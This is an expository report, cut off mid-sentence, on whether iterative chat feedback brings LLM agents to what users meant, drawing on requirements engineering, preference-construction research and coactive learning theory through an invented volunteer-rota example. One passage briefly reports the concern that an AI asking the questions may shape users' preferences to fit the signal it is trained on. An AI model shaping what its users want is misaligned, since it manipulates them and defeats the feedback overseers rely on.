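# Does iterative feedback converge on what the user actually meant?

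## Giving an AI system a task through conversation

People usually give tasks to a large language model, a program trained on text to produce text, through conversation. They type a request, look at the result, say what is wrong with it and look again. They do the same with agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a code editor or a calendar so that they can carry out tasks as well as describe them. Users don't need to specify much at the start, but they rely on their corrections to bring the result in line with what they meant. Long before language models existed, software engineers were arguing about whether corrections do this.

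In an invented example, the volunteer coordinator of a small charity asks a coding agent for a program that assigns volunteers to shifts. She lists the shifts, the volunteers and the days each volunteer can come. She does not mention that nobody may work a late shift and then the early shift the next morning. Everyone at the charity knows this rule, so nobody has ever had to write it down.

### The feedback loop

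The loop begins with a request, which is whatever the user types in a given turn, and the system then has to interpret it. The coordinator's message leaves open how many people each shift needs, whether the work should be divided evenly, and what the program should do when nobody is free on a Sunday. The agent can ask her about these points or decide them itself. In *Agentic Problem Frames*, Park (2026) compares an agent without background knowledge to a new recruit who fills in incomplete instructions with whatever seems probable.

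The agent next produces an output, here a program and a rota for the coming week. The coordinator inspects the rota but not the code. Programmers often work this way too. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Programming by Chat* that developers who wanted to understand their own projects mostly asked the assistant how the software behaved, and comparatively rarely asked what a given piece of code did.

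Her feedback covers only what she noticed and thought worth mentioning. If she writes that the Saturday names are in the wrong column, the agent learns about only one column, because her silence about the rest may mean that she approves of it or that she has not looked at it. The agent then revises the program. This cycle of output, feedback and revision, called a round, repeats until she stops.

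Users stop giving feedback for various reasons, not only because they are satisfied. In *Conversations in Space*, Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026) studied eight people who use language models intensively at work. Six complained that they had to either accept an output as it stood or regenerate all of it. One asked for a fix to a single paragraph and received a different essay. Another admitted to leaving a result alone when it was "90% right" because they feared a revision would ruin the part that worked. The sample is small, but the habit matters when reading chat logs, because this user looks the same there as a satisfied one.

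### An older version of the same problem

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that studies how builders find out what to build. In *Requirements Engineering*, Nuseibeh and Easterbrook describe it broadly as the process of discovering a system's purpose. Usually, a client has a problem and an analyst finds out the requirements through interviews, questions, drafts or observation, which is called elicitation. An agent that takes instructions in a chat does both the analyst's job and the programmer's.

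Bell and Thayer, at the defence contractor TRW, asked early on in *Software Requirements* whether requirements arise naturally from an obvious need or come only through diligent effort, and even then contain faults. They analysed data on two very different types of software requirements and found surprisingly similar problems in both, so it is hard to blame the problems on one careless team or one awkward kind of project.

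Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, recommended that developers establish requirements through planned iteration, including rapid prototypes. Developers cannot just build what the client asks for because, as Brooks put it, "the client does not know what he wants". He also thought that no part of the work was harder to fix later than the requirements. A language model's first answer is in effect a rapid prototype that now costs almost nothing to produce.

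Even when prototypes are easy to build, two parties can still use the same words differently. According to *Requirements Elicitation*, a 2005 survey, concepts that one community defines clearly can be opaque to another, and people often fail to notice. To the coordinator, "late shift" means that somebody locks up and goes home tired, but in a scheduling program it may be a column label.

Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, explains why the field ended up with a loop rather than a sequence of steps. It is useful to describe a problem separately from any solution, but in practice nobody can do this completely. Users who see an early prototype usually think of new things they want it to do, and delivering the finished system changes the situation that the problem statement described. Some teams respond by freezing the requirements early, and they risk delivering something useless.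 Others write nothing down, which Easterbrook says risks a chaotic process that never converges on a useful product.

### Need, requirement and specification

This report distinguishes between what somebody wants, what they asked for and what the program is supposed to do, which people treat as the same in everyday speech. A *need* is whatever has to be true in the user's world for the result to serve its purpose, whether or not anyone has said it. A *requirement* is a need that someone has written down as a condition the result must meet. The *specification* is the full set of conditions that the builder, human or AI, is working to. A request is *underspecified* when several materially different results would satisfy it.

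In a simplified version of the rota, suppose four volunteers are free all week and cover one early and one late shift a day, with a different person on each. Each day then allows 4 × 3 = 12 assignments, and the week allows 12⁷, or about 35.8 million rotas. The unspoken rule excludes one volunteer from every early shift after the first day, which leaves 12 × 9⁶, or about 6.4 million. An agent that picked at random among the rotas matching the request would break the rule about 82% of the time. Otherwise, the first rota would follow the rule by chance, and the coordinator would have nothing to object to until some later week.

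The standard account of how the pieces fit together comes from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. Zave recalls that basic issues in the subject puzzled them, and that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood those issues better. Their framework, which they published in 1997 as "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", turns on one relation:

K, S ⊢ R

R stands for the requirements and S for the specification. K is domain knowledge, meaning statements that are true of the world whatever the machine does. The symbol ⊢ means that R can be proved from K and S together.

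S is not enough by itself, and Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses a lift to show why. The customer wants the car to come to the floor where somebody pressed the button. The control program can only set the motor's direction, switch the motor on and off, and read sensors in the shaft, so whether the car reaches the floor also depends on how the equipment behaves. In Jackson's example, the sensor for upward travel comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and a rising car coasts 8 inches after the motor goes off. A program that switches the motor off at the sensor therefore stops the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If a worn brake let the car coast 12 inches, the same program would still satisfy its specification, but the car would stop nearly four inches above the floor.

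Easterbrook gives a case with worse consequences, also from Jackson. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft after landing but is dangerous in the air, so the requirement is to enable it only when the aircraft is moving on the runway. Software cannot sense "moving on the runway", so the specification enables reverse thrust exactly when the wheel sensors send pulses. The proof then needs two statements in the domain knowledge K, that pulses mean the wheels are turning and that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The flight computer failed to detect the landing, and reverse thrust would not engage. The aircraft overran the runway and two people died. A false statement in K was one of the contributing factors.

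The coordinator's scheduler fails in the same way, only less dramatically:

- R: the charity can run every rota that the program publishes.
- S: every shift has a volunteer who is free that day, and nobody has two shifts on one day.
- K, as the agent guessed it: volunteers can work any combination of shifts on the days they are free.

R follows from this K and this S. But K is false, so the rota can be unusable even if the program implements S correctly. Once somebody supplies the true statement, that the charity does not let anyone follow a late shift with an early one, the proof visibly fails. The repair is to add a line to S: no volunteer *v* may have both the late shift on day *d* and the early shift on day *d* + 1.

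Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes Zave and Jackson's conditions for requirements work to be complete. Two of them require proofs, one that the domain knowledge K and the specification S together entail the requirements R, and the other that K and S do not contradict each other. (In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so without the second proof a specification that contradicted K would count as meeting every requirement.) Another condition limits S to what the machine shares with its surroundings. The remaining two rely on people checking informally that each statement in K is true and that R expresses all the customer's desires. Jureta also shows that if R is dropped from the problem, any specification consistent with K becomes a solution. A one-line request to an agent comes fairly close to that situation.

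Testing against S will not expose the gap. Easterbrook distinguishes verification, which is checking that a program meets its specification and that the specification meets the stated requirements, from validation, which is checking that the stated requirements and domain knowledge match the world. Computers can do much of the verification, but validation always involves somebody's judgement, and *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025) notes that it depends heavily on knowing the domain. If an agent based a hundred tests for the scheduler on the same S, the scheduler might pass them all, but none would check for a late shift followed by an early one.

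Park extends the relation to language-model agents. A request such as "prepare for a business trip" is inherently incomplete, so Park proposes that the system complete the specification just before it acts, using company policies, manuals and past records, and then check what actually changed in the world. Two scenarios, business travel and the supervision of industrial equipment, illustrate how this would work, but they do not measure how often it does. The scheme also helps only with domain knowledge that somebody has recorded, so it would not supply the charity's rule, which is not in any manual.

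### How developers specify by chat

Tang and colleagues studied the loop in everyday programming by collecting 74,998 messages that 899 developers had sent in 11,579 chat sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot, AI assistants that work inside a code editor. The sessions date from September 2024 to March 2026. The developers used a tool that automatically saves chats in the project's folder, and they had made those folders public, so the chats were not written for a study. A language model sorted the messages by purpose into twenty categories. It reached an average F1 score of 0.80 on 400 messages that two researchers had labelled by hand, where 1 would mean that it found every label and added no false ones.

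Requests to build something new made up 5.86% of the messages, while requests to adjust existing or half-finished code made up 24.84%. Tang and colleagues call this pattern *progressive specification*, meaning that developers work towards the result through successive instructions instead of describing the whole task at the start. The two percentages are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the second category includes any change to existing code, even when the developer fully describes the change in one request.

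Opening messages averaged 1,003 characters and later messages 499. Opening messages more often asked for something new (15.89% against 4.03%) and more often supplied background information (11.82% against 7.84%). Corrections of output that ran but missed the developer's intent were almost absent from opening messages but appeared in 8.40% of later ones. Some of that rise is inevitable, since an opening message usually has no output to correct. But the researchers also read samples from every category and found later messages that introduced constraints the developer had not stated before. Some later messages redirected the assistant to an instruction it had ignored, while others added something new, as when a developer added a field on the server and asked for the interface to match. A third of all messages were 50 characters or fewer, including "Nope, still gray.", which can't be understood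 without the turns before it.

The median session was three messages long and the longest was 156. Developers often opened a new chat to continue the same task, so a single session often doesn't contain the full specification. The sample leans towards hobby and early-stage work, with a single contributor in 67.3% of the projects, and it excludes command-line agents, which work for longer without direction. The logs record what developers typed but not whether they got what they needed, so when a chat ends after two messages, the developer may have succeeded at the first attempt or given up.

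Some developers tried to preserve their intentions across chats by having the assistant write them into a planning or requirements file that it could consult later. Tang and colleagues point out that the assistant generates this file from the same underspecified messages, so the developer has to check that the file matches the intent as well as that the code matches the file. A requirements file for the charity's scheduler would list the shifts, the volunteers and their free days, and the coordinator might well read it and find nothing wrong.

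## Four things "what the user meant" can refer to

The coordinator may read a requirements file that lacks the late-shift rule and approve it. If somebody asks her about late shifts a minute later, she will say that of course nobody can close up and then open the next morning. Both answers are hers, and either could count as what she meant. At least four things could:

- The *literal request* is what the user typed, taken at its word.
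- The *prior intention* is what the user had in mind when asking. It includes conditions that the user was not thinking about but would have confirmed if somebody had raised them before any output existed.
- The *judgement on sight* is the user's verdict on looking at a result.
- The *informed judgement* is the user's verdict after using the result, or after learning facts about it that did not show at first.

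For the charity's scheduler, each of these can lead to a different rota. Rota A satisfies the literal request by putting a free volunteer on every shift, but it has the same person lock up on Monday night and open on Tuesday morning. Rota B satisfies the coordinator's prior intention, because it follows the late-shift rule and rotates everybody through all the shifts, which she had assumed was the only fair way. Rota C gives each volunteer the same shifts every week. She would have turned that down if somebody had proposed it, but she prefers it when she sees it laid out, because people will remember when to come. Two months later, the only volunteer who knows how to lock up on Saturdays goes on holiday, and the coordinator now wants rota D, which has fixed shifts with one swap a month.

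The informed judgement is usually the best evidence of the need, but the two can differ. If nobody had gone on holiday, the coordinator might have used rota C for years without learning that the charity depended on one person every Saturday.

### Gabriel's six goals

Philosophers of AI have drawn similar distinctions. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six possible goals for AI alignment, mostly for the case of one person directing one agent. An agent that follows *instructions* risks taking them too literally, as happened when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. An agent that follows *expressed intentions* avoids this if it understands enough about language and culture, but people's intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful.

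*Revealed preferences* are those an observer infers from behaviour, but many different goals could explain the same behaviour. If the first rota happens to follow the late-shift rule and the coordinator accepts it, she may care about the rule or may never have heard of it. People also choose things that harm them, and people who have had little may learn to ask for little. *Informed preferences* are what the person would want if rational and fully informed. Using these avoids many mistakes, but nobody can observe them directly, so the system has to correct the preferences it does observe. The last two goals are the person's *interests*, meaning what is objectively good for them, and *values*, meaning what the agent morally ought to do as the individual or society defines it.

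Gabriel's "instructions" correspond to the literal request, and "expressed intentions" to the prior intention. Revealed preferences, such as the one a user shows by pressing "accept" in a chat, are normally judgements on sight. Informed preferences come closest to the informed judgement, but Gabriel's are hypothetical, whereas a real user reaches the informed judgement on a particular day with whatever she has learned by then. Interests and values have no counterpart among the four targets because they do not depend on the user's verdict, which is all a feedback loop receives. A user can repeatedly approve a program that is bad for her or unfair to somebody else.

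### Cases where the targets conflict

Rota C is a draft that the user likes but would have rejected in advance. She may have learned from the draft how easy fixed shifts are to remember, in which case her earlier view was a guess and she is right to drop it. Or she may like the draft simply because it looks finished. We can't tell which from her approval alone.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured how far approval can diverge from a later verdict. They gave each participant a shopping requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants questioned a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and participants rated the service again. A chatbot trained on feedback given straight after a conversation scored 3.74 at first and 2.65 afterwards. Another, trained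 on feedback given after a simulated outcome, scored 3.69 and then 3.71. The first ratings were nearly equal, but the regret rate, which reflects how often buyers chose to return the product, was 0.64 for the first chatbot and 0.23 for the second. Because participants worked to requirements somebody else had set and learned only one fact about a product they never used, the study shows the effect of fuller information but not of use.

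A user can also be wrong about her own workplace. Suppose the coordinator tells the agent that Tomasz is free on Wednesdays, but he started a college course last month and no longer is. The rota puts him on Wednesdays, as she asked and intended, and it looks right to her, but nobody is there to unlock the door that day. More rounds of feedback would not have helped unless she checked his availability, because she would have judged each rota by the same false belief.

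She also had two intentions that conflicted without her knowing it. She meant Tomasz to work on Wednesdays, and she meant somebody available to work on Wednesdays. Gabriel mentions the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions are parts of larger plans, which people leave incomplete and fill in later. An agent with access to Tomasz's calendar could serve the larger plan by replacing him. It would do better to tell her about the conflict, because the calendar might be out of date, and replacing him without telling her would then be a mistake.

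Finally, the coordinator types the requests, but other people work the shifts. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) points out that research has tended to align systems with a single human operator, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user. The volunteers' limits are among the coordinator's needs, whether or not she has thought about them, because the charity cannot run if a rota exhausts the volunteers and they stop coming. But suppose one volunteer has worked every Saturday night for three years and no longer expects anything better. The charity may run well because he puts up with this, and the coordinator may be satisfied even after long use. The rota is still unfair to him, and her feedback is unlikely to reveal it.

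### The objection that there is nothing to converge on

The definition of the prior intention has a weak point. It includes what the user *would have* confirmed if asked, and psychologists have found that people's answers often depend on how they are asked. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews about 25 years of this research. It quotes a story in which a baseball umpire says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks that preferences about important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices likewise don't exist until people are asked for them.

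Applied to requirements, the argument runs as follows:

1. A loop can converge on what the user meant only if the user meant something before the loop began.
2. If a person already prefers one option to another, equivalent ways of asking will bring out the same preference.
3. In important, complex and unfamiliar choices, equivalent ways of asking bring out different preferences.
4. So in such choices people construct the preference while answering.
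5. Many decisions about what software should do are choices of this kind, and each round of feedback is a way of asking.
6. So for those decisions the rounds create the target, and there was nothing to converge on.

Premise 3 has good experimental support. Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet then put a higher selling price on the riskier one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit findings of such reversals with an experiment that addressed thirteen possible flaws, but to their surprise the reversals remained. In a later experiment, only 10% of the reversals came from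 circular preferences. The other 90% occurred because choosing and pricing drew out different preferences.

Premise 2 is less secure, since a person with only a slight preference may also answer inconsistently. The casino bets were worth the same on average:

(11 × 12 − 1 × 24) / 12 = (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 = 9 chips

Gamblers would probably prefer winning 12 chips to losing 24 however they were asked. But near-ties don't explain every case in which the form of a question changes the answer. In another experiment that Slovic describes, participants chose between two road-safety programmes, and 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other participants filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied the same choice. People have views about lives and money, but these participants evidently had no settled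 rate for trading one against the other.

Some evidence for premise 5 comes from software. In *How Do Requirements Evolve During Elicitation?* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Debnath, 2022), a fictional customer studied about 50 user stories, which are short statements of what some kind of user wants to do. Analysts interviewed this customer twice, two weeks apart, and then wrote 50 to 60 stories of their own. In a sample of 30 analysts, between 30% and 38% of the stories contained only what the customer had started with, between 54% and 63% refined the customer's ideas, and between 12% and 20% were about something new. Ferrari and colleagues conclude that customers and analysts create requirements together. However, the customer was playing a part and had no working life to check suggestions against. A real customer might have recognised some of the "new" stories as things she had always needed.

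If the objection is right, it is a particular problem when an AI system asks the questions. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that the system then helps produce the signal its developers want it to satisfy. Counting satisfied preferences would not distinguish a system that respects its users from one that shapes what they want. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), changing the wording of the question can shift the preferences people express, although the effect varies with the setting.

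### How much of the objection holds

The late-shift rule existed before the coordinator opened the chat, and she would recognise a breach at once, no matter how someone pointed it out. Much of what people need from software is also settled beforehand, such as tax rates and opening hours. In the experiments on gambles and road safety, people had to weigh one good against another, so the results give little reason to doubt that such constraints exist in advance.

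People can also have a leaning towards something they have never met. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, give the example of a child who has never eaten chocolate but has a disposition towards sweet foods, and who prefers chocolate to broccoli on first tasting both. They discuss a formula from Tversky and Simonson that combines the two influences:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ · g(x, S)

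Here x is an option, S is the set of options on offer, v(x) is the value the person attaches to x regardless of context, g(x, S) is the part that depends on context, and θ is the weight of that part. For a rota that breaks the late-shift rule, v is so low that the coordinator will reject it whatever the other drafts are. Between rotating and fixed shifts, v may hardly differ, so which draft the coordinator sees first could determine the choice. The objection is right about choices like this second one. As Kivetz and colleagues admit, it is difficult to test whether a particular choice came from a disposition or from the context.

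Some experiments with language models assume that the user has a disposition. In *DISCOVERLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) train models to help users form their intents, but their simulated user can adopt only preferences it already leans towards. They acknowledge that real users may construct their intents entirely in the conversation.

The step from premise 3 to premise 4 also depends on what "construct" means. *Values and preferences* (2011) separates two senses. All preferences are constructed if that means they change with context. Many are constructed if it means people calculate them while choosing, and the useful question is then to what degree. Someone who calculates an answer may still base it on something she already cared about.

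Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, place the ratings that developers use to train language models on a spectrum. It runs from non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no view at all, to stable preferences, with constructed preferences in between. They examined 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, including a routine reply to "Hello" that one person scored 10, 50 and 100. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, mostly about questions of value, where a neutral answer can seem either balanced or evasive. Because they selected these cases for inconsistency, the proportions don't show how common each type is in ratings generally. In a second dataset, 70.8% of the paired scores for prompts with the same meaning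 differed by 15 points or less.

Using a result can also show that it is wrong, even when the preference for it was constructed. If the draft led the coordinator to prefer fixed shifts, using the rota would still reveal that nobody else can lock up on that Saturday. But *Preference construction and preference stability* notes that construction can influence how people experience an outcome as well as what they predict. The way the agent presented the rota may therefore affect how content the coordinator is with it, though not whether somebody locked the door.

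Slovic reports that economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets by using repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A chat has repetition and feedback, but seldom penalties. Even when people learn to answer consistently, they may not have held the preference they end up expressing from the start.

So the objection fails for constraints and facts about the user's world, but it is a serious one for trade-offs and matters of taste. In those cases the user may have no prior intention for feedback to converge on, so it makes more sense to ask whether the user still holds the preference after using the result, and whether they would have arrived at it from a different first draft.

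### Which target the evidence measures

Benchmarks for coding agents usually score a program with hidden tests. In the SWE-bench family, the tests come from real projects, where a developer made a change, often after long discussion with the project's maintainers, and wrote tests for it. The tests thus reflect the outcome of feedback between people, while the agent receives only a description of the problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in one such benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Some tests enforce details that the description never mentions, and others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. A pass measures the written part of the prior intention if the tests match the description, but otherwise it may measure only how closely the agent's program resembles the developer's.

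Passing hidden tests is also different from satisfying a person who reads the code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 patches by AI agents without telling them who had written each one. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have refused roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, after an adjustment for noise in their decisions. The adjustment was necessary because they accepted only 68% of a set of human patches that the projects had merged. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each, so the study is better evidence about what tests measure than about what agents can do now.

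Experiments that simulate a user with a fixed hidden goal measure the prior intention by design, because such a user cannot sensibly change its mind after seeing a draft. User ratings and the corrections in chat logs, such as those Tang and colleagues counted, measure the judgement on sight.

Change requests that arrive after delivery come closest to the informed judgement, but a user may ask for a change because the program was wrong, because the charity has changed, or because she likes the program and wants more from it. A change request is evidence of a miss only if the need already existed at delivery. From the first week of rota C, the charity depended on one person to lock up on Saturdays, so a request to fix that would count, but a request to add a Sunday shift that the charity introduced in the spring would not.

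## What convergence means and what would guarantee it

Even when everybody agrees on the target, people can mean different things by saying that a chat converged. They may mean that the changes stopped, that the result came out right, or that a different first draft would have led to the same result. These are separate properties:

- A loop *settles* if the result stops changing from some round on.
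- A loop is *accurate* if the result matches the target.
- A loop is *path independent* if different first drafts end in the same place.

Only accuracy measures how close the result is to what the user meant, so convergence on that target has to mean that the result becomes more accurate from round to round.

### How the three properties come apart

Suppose the coordinator approves the first rota that looks tidy, even though it breaks the late-shift rule. A different first draft would have led her to approve a different rota with a different fault. The loop has settled, but it is neither accurate nor path independent.

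Now suppose the agent rebuilds the whole rota whenever she asks for larger print, and every version happens to meet all her needs. The rota is accurate in every round, but it never settles, and two such chats could end with different rotas.

Path independence can also occur alone. The coordinator complains that Tomasz has every Saturday, so the agent gives all the Saturdays to Ruth. When the coordinator complains about that too, the agent gives them back to Tomasz. If every first draft leads into this cycle, the starting point makes no difference, but the rota never settles and is always wrong.

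*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (2022) reports a similar separation in neural networks that solve a problem by repeating the same computation. These networks could be path independent and accurate even when the computation did not settle. Path independence and settling are still related. When a network was path independent on most problems, the exceptions were almost always problems on which the computation diverged.

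A feedback loop can settle on the wrong answer if nothing corrects the agent's beliefs. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) defines a *steady state* as one in which today's best action produces no observation that changes the agent's beliefs, so the same action is best again tomorrow. Those beliefs can be false. For example, if the agent assumes that volunteers can work any combination of shifts, and the coordinator never comments on combinations, every rota she approves leaves that assumption in place.

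Accuracy is the property that matters for the late-shift rule. Path independence matters more for questions of taste, such as whether shifts are fixed or rotating, where the first draft may have created the user's final preference. But requiring the same rota every time would be too strict. Even with four volunteers, millions of rotas follow the late-shift rule, and two chats can harmlessly end with different ones that serve the charity equally well.

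### Coactive learning

The best-developed theory of learning from a user's corrections is coactive learning. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015), in *Coactive Learning*, studied systems that face a long series of tasks for the same user, such as search queries. In each task, the system proposes something, and the user responds with something slightly better, but not necessarily the best available, and gives no scores.

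For the charity, each task could be one week's rota. Let x be the week's circumstances, y the rota the system proposes, y′ the coordinator's improved version and y⁺ the best possible rota. The theory assumes that the rota's value to her, its utility, is a weighted sum:

U(x, y) = u · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of numbers, called features, that describe the rota, such as how evenly it shares out the Saturdays. The list u holds the weight she gives each feature. The system can calculate φ but isn't given u.

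Her corrections also have to be good enough. Feedback is *strictly α-informative* if each correction recovers at least a fraction α of the shortfall, where α is between 0 and 1:

U(x, y′) − U(x, y) ≥ α · [U(x, y⁺) − U(x, y)]

If the proposed rota is worth 0.5, her version 0.6 and the best rota 0.9, she has recovered 0.1 of the 0.4 shortfall, so α is 0.25. Real users sometimes fall below this standard or make things worse. In the theory, *slack* is the amount by which they miss the standard.

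The simplest algorithm, the *preference perceptron*, keeps an estimate w of the user's weights, starting from zero. It proposes whichever rota scores highest under w. After each correction, it adds the difference between the two versions' features:

w ← w + φ(x, y′) − φ(x, y)

Suppose a rota has two features, the number of late shifts followed by early ones and the evenness of the Saturdays, both scaled to small numbers. The system proposes a rota with features (0.4, 0.5), and the coordinator changes it to one with (0.1, 0.4). The weights become (−0.3, −0.1). The system has learned that she dislikes late shifts followed by early ones, but it has also wrongly learned that she dislikes evenness, because her change happened to make the Saturdays less even. If she later corrects an uneven rota and the difference is (0, 0.3), the weights become (−0.3, 0.2), and the weight on evenness now has the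 right sign.

*Regret* is the amount by which a proposal falls short of the best one. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that after T tasks

average regret ≤ 2R‖u‖ / (α√T) + (average slack) / α

where R is the greatest length that the feature list φ can have and ‖u‖ is the length of the user's weight list. The proof is short. Write Δ for the difference φ(x, y′) − φ(x, y) in one task, and leave out the slack.

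1. An update changes ‖w‖² to ‖w‖² + 2w·Δ + ‖Δ‖². The system chose y because it scored highest under w, so w·Δ is zero or negative. Since ‖Δ‖ is at most 2R, each task adds at most 4R² to ‖w‖². After T tasks, ‖w‖ is at most 2R√T.
2. The final w is the sum of all the differences Δ. So u·w is the total utility that the user's corrections added.
3. The product u·w cannot exceed ‖u‖ times ‖w‖ (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the corrections added at most 2R‖u‖√T in total.
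4. Each correction recovered at least a fraction α of the shortfall, so the total shortfall is at most 2R‖u‖√T / α. Dividing by T gives the bound.

If the system kept making large mistakes, the useful corrections would push w towards u faster than w can grow.

### What the bound promises

If R and ‖u‖ are both 1 and there is no slack, the bound is 2/(α√T). When each correction recovers half the shortfall (α = 0.5), the bound falls to 0.1 after 1,600 tasks, which would take a charity that draws up one rota a week almost 31 years. When each recovers a tenth (α = 0.1), it takes 40,000 tasks. Utilities on this scale lie between −1 and 1, so no proposal can fall short by more than 2, and at α = 0.1 the bound is uninformative for the first 100 tasks because it doesn't drop below 2 until after that.

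The bound is a worst-case guarantee about an average over many tasks, so it doesn't predict how one chat will go. Shivaswamy and Joachims show that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general. However, each task in their proof depends on a feature no other task involves, so nothing the system learns carries over. One charity's weekly rotas have much more in common with each other. In Shivaswamy and Joachims's simulations of web search and film recommendation, regret usually fell substantially within tens or hundreds of tasks.

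They also checked whether people's behaviour provides the required kind of improvement. In a search study with 16 students, they built an improved ranking by moving every result a student had clicked to the top. The new ranking was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%, according to independent relevance judgements. This supports the assumption for search, where users improve a list just by clicking, but improving a rota or a program takes more work.

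Stronger feedback gives stronger guarantees. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* that if the user always answers with the best option, total regret stays below a fixed multiple of n, the number of features, however many tasks follow. Sakaue (2026) reduces this bound to a multiple of √n, the best possible order, in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*. However, the multiple in Sakaue's proof is about two million, and it is not known whether any algorithm can match the √n rate in a practical running time.

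The argument by Cai and colleagues also works if the user's version is only no worse than the system's, but it then measures regret against the user's version. A coordinator who made only tiny repairs could satisfy that condition while every rota stayed far from the best. The α-informative condition prevents this by limiting the shortfall from the best rota to at most 1/α times the shortfall from hers. With three features and α = 0.1, the paper's constants bring average regret down to 0.1 after about 6,200 tasks instead of 40,000.

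Bad corrections do more lasting damage. The coactive bound divides the average slack by α, so an average slack of 0.02 at α = 0.1 adds 0.2 to the bound no matter how many tasks follow. When Shivaswamy and Joachims simulated search users whose judgements did not fit the weighted-sum model, regret stopped falling before it reached zero. It was slightly higher when those users inspected 25 results instead of 10, because they had more chances to promote a result that only seemed relevant. Some other algorithms use each choice to rule out possible preferences. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) notes that a suboptimal choice can make them rule out the true ones.

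In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) extend the method to language models by treating the user's edited draft as the improved version. Their bound depends on how well the model learns to rank pairs of texts, and they do not expect a simple formula for that in deep networks. They trained models on tens of thousands of comparisons, with another language model standing in for the user. On a summarising task, GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original 67% of the time, compared with 56% for a model trained on choices between two of its own drafts. The model kept learning even when over 35% of the simulated edits made the summary worse. But these results come from training a model on many drafts, and a user who wants one document won't supply thousands of corrections.

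A guarantee for a single target is closer to what happens in a chat. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe (2017), in *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning*, consider an algorithm that proposes a candidate, which the user either accepts or faults for a specific mistake. They treat the candidates as points in a network. A correct response must name a point on a shortest path from the proposal to the target, so following it never leads away from the target. Their algorithms can learn efficiently even if many responses are wrong, as long as each is correct with a probability above one half.

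The user doesn't have to correct everything at once. *Learning from partial correction* (Dasgupta and Luby, 2017) analyses an expert who fixes only part of a wrong answer, for example by saying that a tree of animals should group dolphins with whales, not zebras. The coordinator does this when she fixes one Saturday and ignores the rest of the week.

But neither result helps with a fault that the user never sees. An algorithm can correct for occasional slips by collecting more responses. If the coordinator doesn't think of the late-shift rule when she looks at a rota, she will probably miss the same fault however many times she is asked.

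### When users discover new criteria

Coactive learning assumes that the system's features cover everything the user cares about. If the scheduler has no feature for late shifts followed by early ones, it cannot learn a rule about them, however many rotas the user corrects. *Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2017) lets the user add features while working.

Their system asks for an improved version, as before, and sometimes also asks why it is better. The user's reason becomes a new feature with an initial weight of zero, which later corrections adjust. To limit the effort, the system asks for a reason only when no set of weights on its current features can explain all the corrections so far. For example, the coordinator might give up some evenness one week and restore it the next, with no other change the system can detect. If she explains that she was separating a late shift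 from an early one, both corrections make sense.

The regret bound keeps its earlier form but gains a term for missing features:

average regret ≤ 2R‖u‖ / (α√T) + (average slack + average η) / α

Here η is the part of each improvement that comes from features the system doesn't yet have. A good answer to "why?" removes the largest part of it.

Teso and colleagues tested this on 20 simulated users, each looking for the best point on a grid as judged by 50 features. Every round concerned the same choice, so the test resembles a chat more than the search experiments do. A learner that had all 50 features from the start reached zero median loss in 11 rounds. The critiquing system started with two features and took 41 rounds, by which point it had about 30. Learners restricted to a fixed 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the features never reached zero. In a harder trip-planning task, the critiquing system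 had about 20 features by round 50 and from then on performed about as well as a learner with 75.

The simulated users had an advantage over real ones because they applied all their criteria to every comparison from the beginning, and only the system lacked features. A real user may not be applying one of her criteria. If the coordinator's version of the rota breaks the late-shift rule as often as the system's did, the two versions don't differ on that rule, so neither her correction nor her explanation of it will reveal the rule. Once everything else is right, she will return the rota unchanged even though it still falls short, and the α-informative condition will fail.

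### A toy model of one task

No theorem above predicts how many errors remain after five rounds of an ordinary chat. A toy model at least shows which quantities matter, though its numbers are invented. Let V(t) be the average number of errors, among those the user is able to see, that remain after t rounds:

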